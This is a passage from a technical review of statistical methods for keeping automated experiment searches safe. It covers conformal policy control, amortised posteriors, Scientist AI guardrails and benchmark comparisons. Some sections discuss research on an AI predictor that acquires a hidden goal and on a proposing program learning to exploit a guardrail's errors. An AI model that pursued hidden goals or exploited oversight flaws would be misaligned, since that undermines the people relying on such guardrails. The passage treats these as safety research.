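In the second test, the programs recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. SafeOpt used a guessed norm bound and made unsafe recommendations, although its target was zero. Safe-BOCP met every limit it was given. The third test used a simulated chemical reactor with two settings, temperature and acidity. Safe-BOCP kept to its limit at every noise level, but SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large, because more noise increases the β in its formula. "Unsafe" here meant that the reaction's selectivity was lower than its yield, which is a matter of product quality rather than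 a hazard.

### Replacing the Gaussian process

All these tests used Gaussian processes, but the proof relies only on the count of unsafe runs and the return to the initial safe set. A deep ensemble or a Bayesian neural network could therefore supply μ and σ, and the same guarantee would hold. The program should switch to the initial safe set explicitly when the score reaches 1, because an infinite β has no effect on an experiment for which the network gives σ = 0.

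The guarantee would limit the number of accidents caused by a bad surrogate, but it wouldn't make the search productive. The five-network ensemble that certified everything far from its data would reject distant experiments only with a β above 7.1. Safe-BOCP hardly ever produces a finite β that large, since a score of 0.9999 gives only 3.9 and a score of 1 gives infinity. The program would therefore alternate between approving every distant experiment and repeating old ones until the unsafe results had corrected the networks' predictions. It would need about 11 safe runs to offset each accident.

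Safe-BOCP also needs the result of each run before it approves the next. If a laboratory tests 96 compounds on one plate, β can't change until the whole plate is finished, and all 96 could be unsafe.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal Policy Control builds on conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to any loss with a known maximum B. The loss could be 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, or it could be the number of degrees above the limit, capped at 100, so that a run at 250 °C counts far more than one at 151 °C.

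The laboratory chooses a quantity λ that it can adjust, such as the number of degrees that the certifier subtracts from each predicted margin. It then takes the smallest λ for which

( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration run i. B stands in for the unknown loss of the next run. If the runs are exchangeable and the loss never rises as λ grows, the expected loss of the next run is at most α. Suppose the loss is 1 for a run that passes the test and then overheats. With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, λ must be large enough that no more than four of them have a loss of 1.

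Some losses can rise as λ grows. Suppose the share of passing runs that overheat, averaged over past batches, is 1%, 3%, 7% and 4% at margins of 10, 8, 6 and 4 degrees. With α = 5%, the smallest margin that meets the limit is 4 degrees, but the drop from 7% to 4% may be luck. Prinster and colleagues start at the largest margin and stop before the first one that exceeds the limit, which gives 8 degrees (leaving out the small correction for B). They tested this search on medical answers from a language model, where the loss was the share of false claims left after filtering. The search kept the loss within the limit and retained at least as many true claims as two alternative methods.

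### A trusted policy, a bolder one and a cap

A laboratory can't adjust how dangerous a given recipe is, but it can adjust how often it proposes the recipe. Prinster and colleagues therefore apply risk control to the proposal policy, which is a probability distribution over experiments. The trusted policy π₀ is one whose average loss is already at most α. The optimised policy πₜ has been trained to propose better experiments, and its risk is unknown. The likelihood-ratio cap c combines them into

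π_c(x) ∝ min( πₜ(x), c · π₀(x) ).

Suppose a reactor has three recipes, "usual", "warm" and "hot", which have a 1%, 5% and 40% chance of overheating it. The trusted policy proposes them 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and the optimised policy 10%, 30% and 60% of the time.

| Cap c | Usual | Warm | Hot | Runs that overheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (same as trusted) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 6.9% |
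| 1 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 11.2% |
| 12 (same as optimised) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25.6% |

If the laboratory knew these risks and tolerated 10%, it would set c to 1.6. The cap applies before the program rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1, so the final ratio can exceed c. With c = 2, the hot recipe comes up four times as often as under the trusted policy.

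A recipe that the trusted policy never proposes has a probability of 0 under every cap, so the overlap requirement applies here too.

The program uses rejection sampling to draw from the capped policy. It draws a recipe from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability c · π₀(x)/πₜ(x), or always if this ratio is above 1. With c = 2, it accepts every usual or warm recipe and one in six hot ones, so it keeps about half of all draws. When c is small, drawing from the trusted policy and accepting with probability πₜ(x)/(c · π₀(x)) is more efficient. Neither version requires retraining, so the laboratory can reuse the same two policies with a different α.

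Conformal Policy Control limits how often risky recipes come up but doesn't label any of them safe, so it is not a certifier in the usual sense. The program may reject a hot recipe now and accept the identical recipe a minute later. Its guarantee doesn't use a network's σ. The policies can be neural networks of any kind, as long as the program can compute how likely each one is to propose a given experiment. A language model that writes sequences one symbol at a time provides these probabilities.

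### Calibration from cautious to bold

The laboratory doesn't know how often each recipe overheats, so it estimates the risk from past runs.

1. It runs experiments from the trusted policy and sets some of the results aside for calibration.
2. The program takes the smallest cap on a list.
3. It gives each calibration run the weight wᵢ = π_c(xᵢ)/π₀(xᵢ).
4. It estimates the risk of the capped policy as

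R(c) = ( Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max · B ) / ( Σ wᵢ + w_max ),

where w_max is the largest weight that the next experiment could have.

5. If R(c) is at most α, it moves to the next larger cap. Otherwise it stops and uses the last cap that passed, or the trusted policy if none did.

The term w_max · B assumes that the next experiment has both the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss. Suppose there are 200 calibration runs of weight 1, none of them unsafe, and the largest possible weight is 10. With B = 1, the estimated risk is

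10 / (200 + 10) ≈ 4.8%.

The program would reject this cap at α = 1%, although no run has been unsafe. At α = 5% the cap passes, but one unsafe run among the 200 would raise the estimate to 11/210, or 5.2%, and the program would reject the cap.

### The theorem and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next experiment is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

Here ε measures how unstable the calibration is. It is the expected relative change in the chosen cap when one result in the calibration data is swapped for another. The theorem assumes that the trusted policy's risk is at most α, that at least one cap passes calibration, and that each policy gives some probability to every experiment the others might propose. (Mixing a little of one policy into the other achieves this.)

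With B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 6.9% for α = 5%, 3.0% for α = 1% (three times the tolerated rate), and about 2.05% for α = 0.05% (41 times the tolerated rate). The stricter the limit, the more the guarantee depends on a stability that the laboratory doesn't know beforehand.

The theorem makes no assumption about how smooth g is. It does require the policy to change smoothly with the cap, but the definition ensures this, since raising c by 10% changes no experiment's probability by more than a factor of 1.1.

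The theorem covers only the exact weights, but these soon take too long to compute, as they do for conformal intervals over many rounds of design. Prinster and colleagues instead approximate them by treating all past experiments as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also estimate w_max as the largest weight in a sample of new proposals. In a large space, a sample can easily miss the few experiments with the largest weights, which makes the estimated risk too low.

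### Results at tolerances of 20% to 60%

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning, in which a program chooses the data that will improve its predictions most. The data described robot-arm movements, aircraft noise and the use of medical services. A Gaussian process predicted the outcomes, and the optimised policy favoured records with a large predicted variance. The datasets contain no safety limit, so they invented one by marking unusual records as likely to be infeasible. An infeasible choice only returned a noisier measurement. With a target of α = 20%, the method kept infeasible choices at that level while prediction error fell. On some datasets, the error fell further than it did without control.

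These campaigns started with about ten calibration records. With ten weights of 1 and a largest weight of 1, the estimated risk can't be lower than 1/11, or about 9%, so a tolerance of 5% would have been impossible to meet at the start.

The sequence test is closer to molecular design. The task was to improve strings of 32 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 32 and scored by an artificial function that imitates protein engineering. Strings that contain a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols are infeasible, like proteins that cells fail to produce. The trusted policy was a small language model trained on about 100,000 strings that a genetic algorithm generated from a single feasible one. The researchers then trained it further towards high scores over 20 rounds, using a method already known to produce many infeasible strings.

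Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. The cap kept that share near the chosen tolerance while scores still improved. At tolerances above 60%, the controlled search did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. In a further test with two continuous settings and a tolerance of 40%, the cap kept violations well below the tolerance, while an existing constrained search exceeded it. The best values found were about equal.

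A tolerance of 60% makes sense when a failure means losing one measurement. For the reactor, keeping the total risk of 100 runs to 5% required limiting the risk to 0.05% per run, 1,200 times stricter. The table shows how many calibration runs the method needs before any cap with a given largest weight can pass, assuming every run is safe and the weights average 1.

| Tolerated rate α | Runs needed, largest weight 1 | Runs needed, largest weight 10 |
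|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 7 |
| 20% | 4 | 40 |
| 5% | 19 | 190 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 19,990 |

At one run an hour, 19,990 runs would take more than two years. The laboratory would also have to justify its trust in the old policy, and showing with 95% confidence that the policy's unsafe rate is at most 0.05% would take about 6,000 runs without a failure. Prinster and colleagues suggest that when little is known about safety, the user can set α high enough that any reasonable baseline qualifies. That is practical for infeasible sequences, but it doesn't help when the hazard determines α.

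### Limiting the risk with high probability

Like that of ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee of Conformal Policy Control holds only on average over calibration sets, so a laboratory with an unusually lucky set may choose a cap that is too loose. In November 2026, Guo and colleagues proposed a version in which the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds α should be at most δ in each round.

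The method starts with a finite list of candidate policies and a safe fallback policy. It estimates each candidate's risk and adds the same allowance q to every estimate. To find q, the program multiplies each past run's contribution to the estimation error by a random number and records the largest resulting error across all candidates. It repeats this many times and sets q to the value that only a share δ of the repetitions exceed. A candidate is acceptable if its estimate plus q is at most α. Because q covers the largest error across the whole list, the laboratory can compare the acceptable candidates and pick the boldest without invalidating the guarantee.

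Guo and colleagues also replace the mixture weights. Their program builds a square table of how likely each past or proposed policy was to choose each experiment. It rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, then takes the weights from the last row. This is still an approximation, but its error was small in their tests.

They tested the method on breast-cancer diagnosis, stock picking and safety questions for a language model, with error-rate limits of 4%, 10% and 10% respectively. It had the lowest risk of the methods compared in all three tests. In filtering medical claims, it kept the risk below the limit much more reliably than the cautious-to-bold search of Prinster and colleagues. None of these tests involved designing experiments.

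The high-probability guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit. Rare failures are the hardest case. Suppose a laboratory has 200 safe runs from a policy it wants to keep using, that policy is the only candidate, and δ is 1%. The method's upper limit on the policy's risk is then about 1.7%, whereas the exact limit for 200 independent runs without a failure is 2.3%. A policy with a true unsafe rate of 2% has a 1.8% chance of producing 200 safe runs and so passing a 1.7% limit, which makes the error probability higher than the intended 1%.

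The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so keeping the total error probability to 10% over 20 rounds requires a δ of 0.5%. At that δ, the gap between the computed limit (1.8%) and the exact one (2.6%) is wider.

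## Amortised posteriors: networks trained to do the inference in advance

With a Gaussian process, an ensemble or a Bayesian neural network, the laboratory has to refit the surrogate whenever new results arrive. An amortised posterior is a network that learns to do this fitting before the campaign begins, by training on a very large number of simulated datasets. During the campaign, it takes the laboratory's results as input and outputs a predictive distribution for an untried experiment in a single pass, without changing its weights.

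A laboratory that does one run an hour gains little from the saved computing time. It benefits more from being able to train the network on any prior that a program can simulate, even if the posterior has no formula.

### Learning from simulated functions

Müller, Feurer and colleagues (2023), in *PFNs4BO*, replace the Gaussian process in an optimiser with a prior-data fitted network. The training works as follows.

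1. A program draws a function from the chosen prior and evaluates it at random settings.
2. It hides some of the values.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives the remaining settings and values and predicts a distribution q for each hidden value.
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty −ln q(y | x, D), where y is the hidden value, x its settings and D the visible data.
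5. It repeats this with millions of new functions.

The average penalty equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact Bayesian prediction and the network's prediction, q. The penalty is lowest when the two predictions agree, so a network that reached this minimum would do exact Bayesian inference under the prior that generated the functions.

The network outputs a histogram instead of μ and σ. A certifier can add up the bars below zero to get the probability that an experiment is unsafe, without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution.

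The prior can also include uncertainty about the kernel. Suppose the laboratory has one noise-free margin of 2 and considers length-scales of 1 and 4 equally plausible. A single measurement is equally likely under both, so they remain equally plausible. At a distance of 1 from the tested run, a Gaussian process gives a risk of practically zero with the longer length-scale and 6.4% with the shorter. A program that fits a single length-scale gives one of these answers, but a network trained on both kinds of function should output the average, 3.2%.

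Müller and colleagues also trained a network on functions drawn from random neural networks with 8 to 15 layers. The trained network approximates the predictions of a Bayesian neural network without approximating the posterior over weights, so the limits on mean-field inference and dropout in the gap between two groups of experiments don't apply. A chemist could write a simulator of reactions that sometimes run away and train a network on that. The chemist could then inspect the assumptions about g in the simulator.

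### How closely the network copies a Gaussian process

For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the network's output can be compared with the exact posterior. In the examples that Müller and colleagues plot, networks trained on 100,000 or fewer simulated datasets did not match the exact posterior, but those trained on 20 million or more matched it almost exactly.

They then compared search results on 1,000 simulated problems for each of three numbers of settings. The other method was a Gaussian process that fitted its own kernel settings. The table shows which method had found the better value after 50 evaluations.

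| Settings | Gaussian process better | Network better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 239 | 555 |
| 2 | 144 | 154 | 702 |
| 10 | 169 | 171 | 660 |

So the network can replace the Gaussian process in a search, at least on functions from its own prior. A certifier needs more than that, because the SafeOpt theorem covers only the exact μ and σ. Suppose that, at every experiment, the network's μ is wrong by at most a and its σ is too small by at most b. Then

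exact lower bound ≥ network's lower bound − a − βb,

and the laboratory can keep the guarantee by demanding a lower bound of a + βb instead of 0. With a = 0.1, b = 0.05 and β = 3, the extra margin is 0.25. But *PFNs4BO* gives no such limits on the error, and the plots can't supply them for experiments they don't show.

Training doesn't enforce them either, because it reduces the average penalty over all training queries. Suppose an experiment has a 1% risk under the exact posterior, but the network puts the risk at 0.1%. If the penalty depends only on whether the outcome is safe or unsafe, this error raises the expected penalty for that experiment by 0.014. If one in 1,000 training queries has such an error, the average rises by 0.000014, too little to notice in a training curve. A search that favours high yields could still find those queries.

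When the prior is a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the network can screen a long list of candidates, and the program can then compute the exact lower bound for the one experiment it selects. The theorem then applies again, but the network's only benefit is to save computing time. With a more complicated prior, there may be no exact answer to check against.

### Outside the training range

The networks in *PFNs4BO* trained on functions with 1 to 18 settings. If a problem has fewer than 18, the program fills the unused places with zeros. The networks can't take a recipe with 20 settings or a molecule without numerical coordinates. Müller and colleagues add that researchers had shown good performance only up to about 1,000 data points.

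Inputs can also be unusual in how they are distributed, because the training settings are uniformly random, whereas a search concentrates its experiments in promising regions. With ten settings, the chance that two random experiments differ by less than a tenth of the range in every setting is at most one in ten million, but a search routinely produces such pairs. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on uniform inputs predicted less accurately on inputs distributed differently. Müller and colleagues report that this problem disappeared when they trained for much longer.

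An exact Gaussian process is guaranteed by its formulas to return to its prior far from the data, but a prior-data fitted network does so only to the extent that it has learned to. Suppose the program scales feed rates of 0 to 2 litres per minute to inputs of 0 to 1, and the laboratory later installs a pump that reaches 3 litres per minute. The new maximum becomes an input of 1.5, which never occurred in training, so nothing guarantees that σ will grow there.

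The measured margins can be out of range too. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their networks tend to do worse on data that are very improbable under the prior, which is less of a problem for Gaussian processes. With a length-scale and prior variance of 1, the margins of two experiments 0.1 apart typically differ by about 0.1. A drop of 2 over that distance would be 20 standard deviations, so the training data would never have included one. Such a drop could occur in a reactor close to running away, where the laboratory most needs the prediction.

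### A policy that chooses safe experiments

Amortisation can also replace the search for the next experiment. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that takes the results so far and directly outputs the next experiment. The aim is to learn an unknown function accurately while keeping every measured margin at or above zero.

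The program draws pairs of functions from Gaussian processes, one for the quantity of interest and one for the safety margin. It raises the average margin in the middle of the space and lowers it towards the edges, because experts usually start a campaign well inside the safe region. The network then runs a simulated campaign on each pair, starting from a few points near the middle. Each experiment earns the score

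−ln p(y) − ln max(γ, P(unsafe)),

where p(y) is the probability density that a Gaussian process gave the result beforehand, P(unsafe) is the predicted risk, and γ is 5%. The first term rewards informative experiments, whose results were hard to predict. The second rewards lower risk, but only down to 5%.

This trades risk against information instead of setting a limit on risk. Doubling the standard deviation of the predicted result raises the first term by ln 2 on average, and doubling the risk from 5% to 10% lowers the second by the same amount. The score treats an experiment with a 10% risk as equal to one with a 5% risk if the riskier one's result is twice as uncertain. The usual test would rule out the riskier experiment however informative it was.

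In practice the policy was safer than this suggests. Li and colleagues tested it on two artificial functions, aerodynamic data for a booster rocket, engine measurements and a high-pressure fluid system. Each task had two to seven settings and was repeated five times. More than 95% of the policy's experiments were safe on every task. It learned about as well as methods based on Gaussian processes, though slightly worse on one artificial function and the fluid system, and was 10 to 600 times faster. On the fluid system it chose an experiment in less than 0.1 seconds, while a Gaussian-process method that is normally fast took 8.4 seconds. That difference could determine whether a machine can use the method while running, but it would not matter to a chemist.

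Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical safety guarantee. They argue that the guarantees of older methods assume well-chosen kernel settings, which real applications rarely have. The criticism is fair, but the new policy also depends on the simulated functions used to train it. For the fluid system, the researchers centred the training length-scales on a plausible value. They leave problems with ten or more settings to future work.

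The policy also can't certify experiments for other programs. It outputs an experiment but no probability that the experiment is safe, so it can't be used to check a molecule that a generator has proposed. It also has no way to indicate that no available experiment is safe enough.

Prior-data fitted networks can do both. The same tests included two of them as certifiers with a 5% risk limit. On the rocket and engine data, they did about as well as Gaussian processes. On the two artificial functions, they either learned poorly or chose unsafe experiments. Both functions have only two settings, so the number of settings can't explain the failures. On the fluid system, the networks ran out of memory because they had to process a million candidates.

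### Averaging over theories of harm

The Scientist AI, the system behind the guardrail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is a much more ambitious version of the idea. It would estimate the probability of harm from a posterior over theories, which are causal explanations of everything observed so far. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. One network would generate theories, and another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions.

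Suppose three theories about a new reaction remain plausible.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reaction stays stable | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| An impurity speeds it up | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| The solvent decomposes | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average probability of harm is 0.028, and the worst case is 0.9. If the network misses the solvent theory and rescales the other two weights, it gives an average of 0.019 and a worst case of 0.2. A laboratory that tolerates a 2% risk would refuse the run with the exact posterior and approve it with the approximate one.

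Even a perfect sampler that draws 100 theories from this posterior has a 37% chance of never drawing the solvent theory. Leaving it out affects the average less than the worst case, but you can't tell from either figure that a theory is missing.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, for the sampling. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a causal diagram. Training adjusts the probability of each step until the chance of producing a particular diagram is proportional to its score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood of the data, the finished diagrams are samples from the posterior. This avoids having to sum the scores of all possible diagrams, the step that makes exact inference impossible in a large space.

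This holds exactly only once training has succeeded everywhere. A GFlowNet usually learns from diagrams it has generated itself, so training may not correct its probabilities for a kind of theory it never generates. According to the paper, researchers have used these methods only for short theories in specific domains and have not yet shown that they scale.

### A bound that holds when the true theory is unknown

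The probability of harm averaged over theories can be too low if the true theory is one considered unlikely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory.

Their strongest result for a campaign starts by sorting the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list if its posterior is at least κ times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. (The paper calls this cutoff α.) Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. If κ < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

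true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the listed theories,

for every experiment and every round at once. This is a uniform guarantee, and earlier results may influence the choice of later experiments, as they do in a proposal loop.

The proof tracks the posterior probability of the true theory as data arrive. The inverse of this probability never increases on average, so the chance that the inverse ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. With probability at least 95%, then, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior. If κ is smaller than that, the true theory stays on the list, and the highest probability of harm on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

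In the reactor example, suppose the three theories had equal prior probabilities and the laboratory sets κ just below its limit.

| Confidence in the bound | κ | Theories listed | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Just under 0.0167 | Stable, impurity | 20% |
| 99% | Just under 0.0033 | All three | 90% |

A simpler version of the bound needs no list, but at 95% confidence it gives a limit of 108% here, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 100%. Another version applies when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. It uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, in this case the impurity theory, and gives a limit of 20%. However, that bound holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

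All these results assume that the true theory is in a countable set (one that could be written as a numbered list), that its prior probability is above zero, and that the program knows the exact posterior. The first two assumptions serve the same purpose as the norm bound in SafeOpt. They are stronger than they look, because κ depends on the prior probability of a theory that nobody has identified. If that theory takes 30 bits to write down, about four typed characters, its prior is roughly one in a billion. At 95% confidence, κ must then be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A network would need about 20 billion draws on average to find a theory with a posterior that small by sampling. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the list is much harder than approximating the posterior.

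The test of the bounds used a simulated machine with ten possible actions. Each action has ten known features, and an unknown list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. Each possible list is a theory, and the 1,024 theories are few enough for exact inference.

Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With κ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With κ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the simple average over theories. With equal priors, the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only when κ is below 0.00005, so the settings that performed well did not have a useful guarantee.

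In a separate test, when κ was large, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, so it was misleading in the same way as average coverage.

The paper also considers faulty records of harm. One theory might predict when the reactor overheats, and another when the thermometer records overheating. As long as the thermometer works, no data can distinguish the two theories. With a small enough κ, both probably stay on the list, so the guardrail could block an experiment that might damage the thermometer. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for errors in a learned posterior, and how to stop a program that proposes actions from learning to exploit those errors.

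### What an honest predictor would guarantee

A network that estimates harm could also be systematically wrong because training has given it a hidden goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the Scientist AI proposal into a formal argument that this is unlikely.

Their design has three main parts. The training data separate facts from claims, so "the supplier stated that the solvent is stable" doesn't count as evidence in the same way as a measurement of its stability. Training rewards a prediction only for its closeness to the Bayesian posterior, not for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much.

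The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The proof groups predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply this share within a group. If R is one in a billion, the probability is at most one in a million when C is 1,000, but the theorem gives no useful bound when C is a billion.

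Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot's guardrail would have to make 10,000 wrong safety judgements in the same direction. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also argue that C is small because training has no signal pointing towards harmful predictors. Neither number can be computed directly in practice, and the paper doesn't prove that either is small in a specific case.

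For a laboratory, the most important restriction is the kind of harm covered. The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A reactor that overheats because the network underestimated one peak temperature falls under this exclusion. The theorem also uses the Bayesian posterior to measure danger, so it does not show whether that posterior reflects the hazard at all.

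According to a separate argument, confident errors become rare as training continues. An example of such an error is the network estimating a risk below 5% when the posterior puts it above 10%. The share of questions with such errors should shrink towards zero if the network converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, which the paper assumes. Even then, a low share of errors across questions doesn't rule out an error on the particular experiment that a search selects.

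Other exclusions include deliberate misuse, adversarial questions and the safety of agents built around the predictor. Small risks can also accumulate. If 100 released answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and these increases added up, the odds would grow about 148-fold. The paper therefore treats the safety of the whole sequence of answers as an additional condition that someone has to check or assume.

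### Checking the posterior against simulated truths

Scientists in other fields have used amortised posteriors for years under the name simulation-based inference. Their simulators turn parameters into data, such as infection rates into case numbers, but they have no practical formula for inferring the parameters from the data, so they train a network to do it using simulated pairs of the two.

*A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans et al., 2021) compared the main algorithms and found that all of them could produce overconfident posteriors. Combining separately trained networks made the results more reliable. As in a deep ensemble, the combined posterior is wider where the networks disagree.

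Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues described in 2018, can detect such overconfidence before a campaign starts.

1. The program draws a function from the prior and simulates some past results.
2. It gives the results to the network and draws 19 possible margins for a new experiment from the predicted distribution.
3. It ranks the true simulated margin among them, from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest).
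4. It repeats this thousands of times and counts the ranks.

If the network's posterior is exact, the true margin and the 19 draws are exchangeable, so the true margin should take each of the 20 ranks 5% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed and the network's σ is half the right size, the true margin comes lowest about 19% of the time, and in those cases a certifier would be too optimistic.

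Passing this test isn't enough, because a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes perfectly. The test also averages over random experiments, so it can miss errors in the few that a search would choose.

A laboratory can deal with the second problem by simulating whole campaigns, including the search rule, and counting how many contain an unsafe run. Simulated accidents do no harm, so the laboratory can run enough campaigns to verify very small error rates, which is impractical in conformal calibration with real experiments. If 10,000 simulated campaigns contain no accident, the true rate for functions from the same prior is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This would give a neural-network certifier a guarantee for the whole campaign, assuming the real g is like a random draw from the prior.

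No simulation can test that assumption, because the simulated truths come from the same prior as the training data. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (2022), Cannon and colleagues found that a wrong simulator could severely damage the results, and that none of the remedies they tried prevented failure in every case.

Real results can at least reveal some mismatches. The program can record the predicted distribution of the margin before each run and check afterwards where the measured margin falls. As Müller and colleagues point out, multiplying the probabilities of successive results gives the probability of the whole dataset under the prior. If this probability is far lower than for simulated datasets, the laboratory should stop trusting the network and widen the prior. The warning comes in time only if the mismatch shows up in runs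 that are still safe, which does not happen in a reactor whose temperature rises gently up to the point of runaway.

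## What has been measured on molecules, sequences and engineering data

A laboratory that can't justify a norm bound or a prior can at least check how well each method has done on real data. Several groups have compared the methods on records whose true values were already known.

### Seven engineering datasets and three levels of shift

In the broadest comparison, an engineering benchmark, Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven datasets: concrete strength, building heating load, power station output, yacht hull drag, wear in a ship's gas turbine, the remaining life of jet engines, and carbon monoxide readings from a street sensor. They required 95% intervals from each method and tuned it on the training data alone, as a laboratory would have to.

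The training and test cases were separated in three ways. A random split gives no shift. Under mild shift, the test cases come more often from one end of a variable's range, such as hot days, but still overlap with the training cases. Under hard shift, all the test cases in five datasets lie beyond the training range. The power-station models, for example, were trained on the coolest three quarters of hours and tested on the hottest quarter. In the other two datasets, the conditions changed instead. The jet engines had a new type of fault, and the street sensor's test data came from its first winter.

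The table shows average coverage for eight of the methods. Width is the average interval length under hard shift, as a share of the whole range of outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
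| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Conformal, constant width (decision trees) | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal, varying width (decision trees) | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal (decision trees) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%, where it answered | 0.36 |

Without shift, the four conformal methods had coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset, consistent with their theoretical guarantee. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval. The four methods missing from the table, which use decision trees or predict quantiles directly, had coverage of 40% to 55%.

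Lawal and colleagues ranked the 11 methods by a score that adds the width of the interval to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. An interval 10 degrees wide that misses by 1 degree scores the same as one 50 degrees wide that contains the true value. Under hard shift they found no consistent difference in rank (p = 0.63), but with only seven datasets the test could easily fail to detect a real one.

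Coverage depended more on the kind of shift than on the method. It averaged 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two where conditions changed. Coverage also fell most where the predictions got worse. The typical prediction error grew 1.4-fold on the power station data and 70-fold on the yacht data. The yacht error grew so much because drag rises steeply above the speeds in the training data, and a reactor close to runaway would behave more like the yachts than the power station.

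### What Gaussian-process coverage costs

The two Gaussian-process methods had the highest coverage under hard shift and also the widest intervals. On the ship turbine, a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel covered every test case, but its intervals were on average twice as wide as the range of outcomes. With intervals that wide, even a prediction at the top of the range has a lower bound near the bottom, so a certifier using them would reject almost every experiment.

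Coverage depended strongly on the choice of kernel. Using the training data to choose among three kernels lowered coverage on the turbine from 100% to 80%, and from 100% to 54% for the conformal version. On the buildings, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%, and from 25% to 72% for the conformal version. A laboratory could not have known beforehand whether coverage would rise or fall. Across all the tuned methods, improvements on held-out training data were associated with improvements under no shift and mild shift (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40), but not under hard shift (0.04).

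A Gaussian process returns to its prior far from the data, but without a valid norm bound its coverage can still fall to 70%. These models had no such bound, estimated their kernel settings from the training data, and used a fixed 1.96 standard deviations. The researchers also rescaled the outcomes to the training data, so a prior based on slow yachts predicts low drag at high speed too. This is probably one reason why the conformal Gaussian process covered only 32% of the yacht cases.

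In winter, cold and ageing changed what a given reading from the street sensor meant. At most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the training range on any single input, so the inputs gave the model little basis for widening its intervals. The Gaussian-process methods had coverage of only 71% to 72%, lower than any other method on this dataset. In one repetition that the researchers followed month by month, coverage was 93% or more on held-out hours from before December, then dropped at once and stayed low all winter. A reactor could change in the same way if a supplier altered the catalyst and nobody recorded it. The settings would still resemble the training data, so σ would stay small and the certifier would keep passing runs.

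### Ensembles, trees and the direction of the error

Rescaling could in principle correct the deep ensemble's uncertainty estimates, which still ranked its errors well under hard shift. It could not fix the constant-width conformal intervals, because their width does not vary with the error. It could do little for the methods that predict quantiles with decision trees, because their median rank correlation between width and error was only 0.22 to 0.23.

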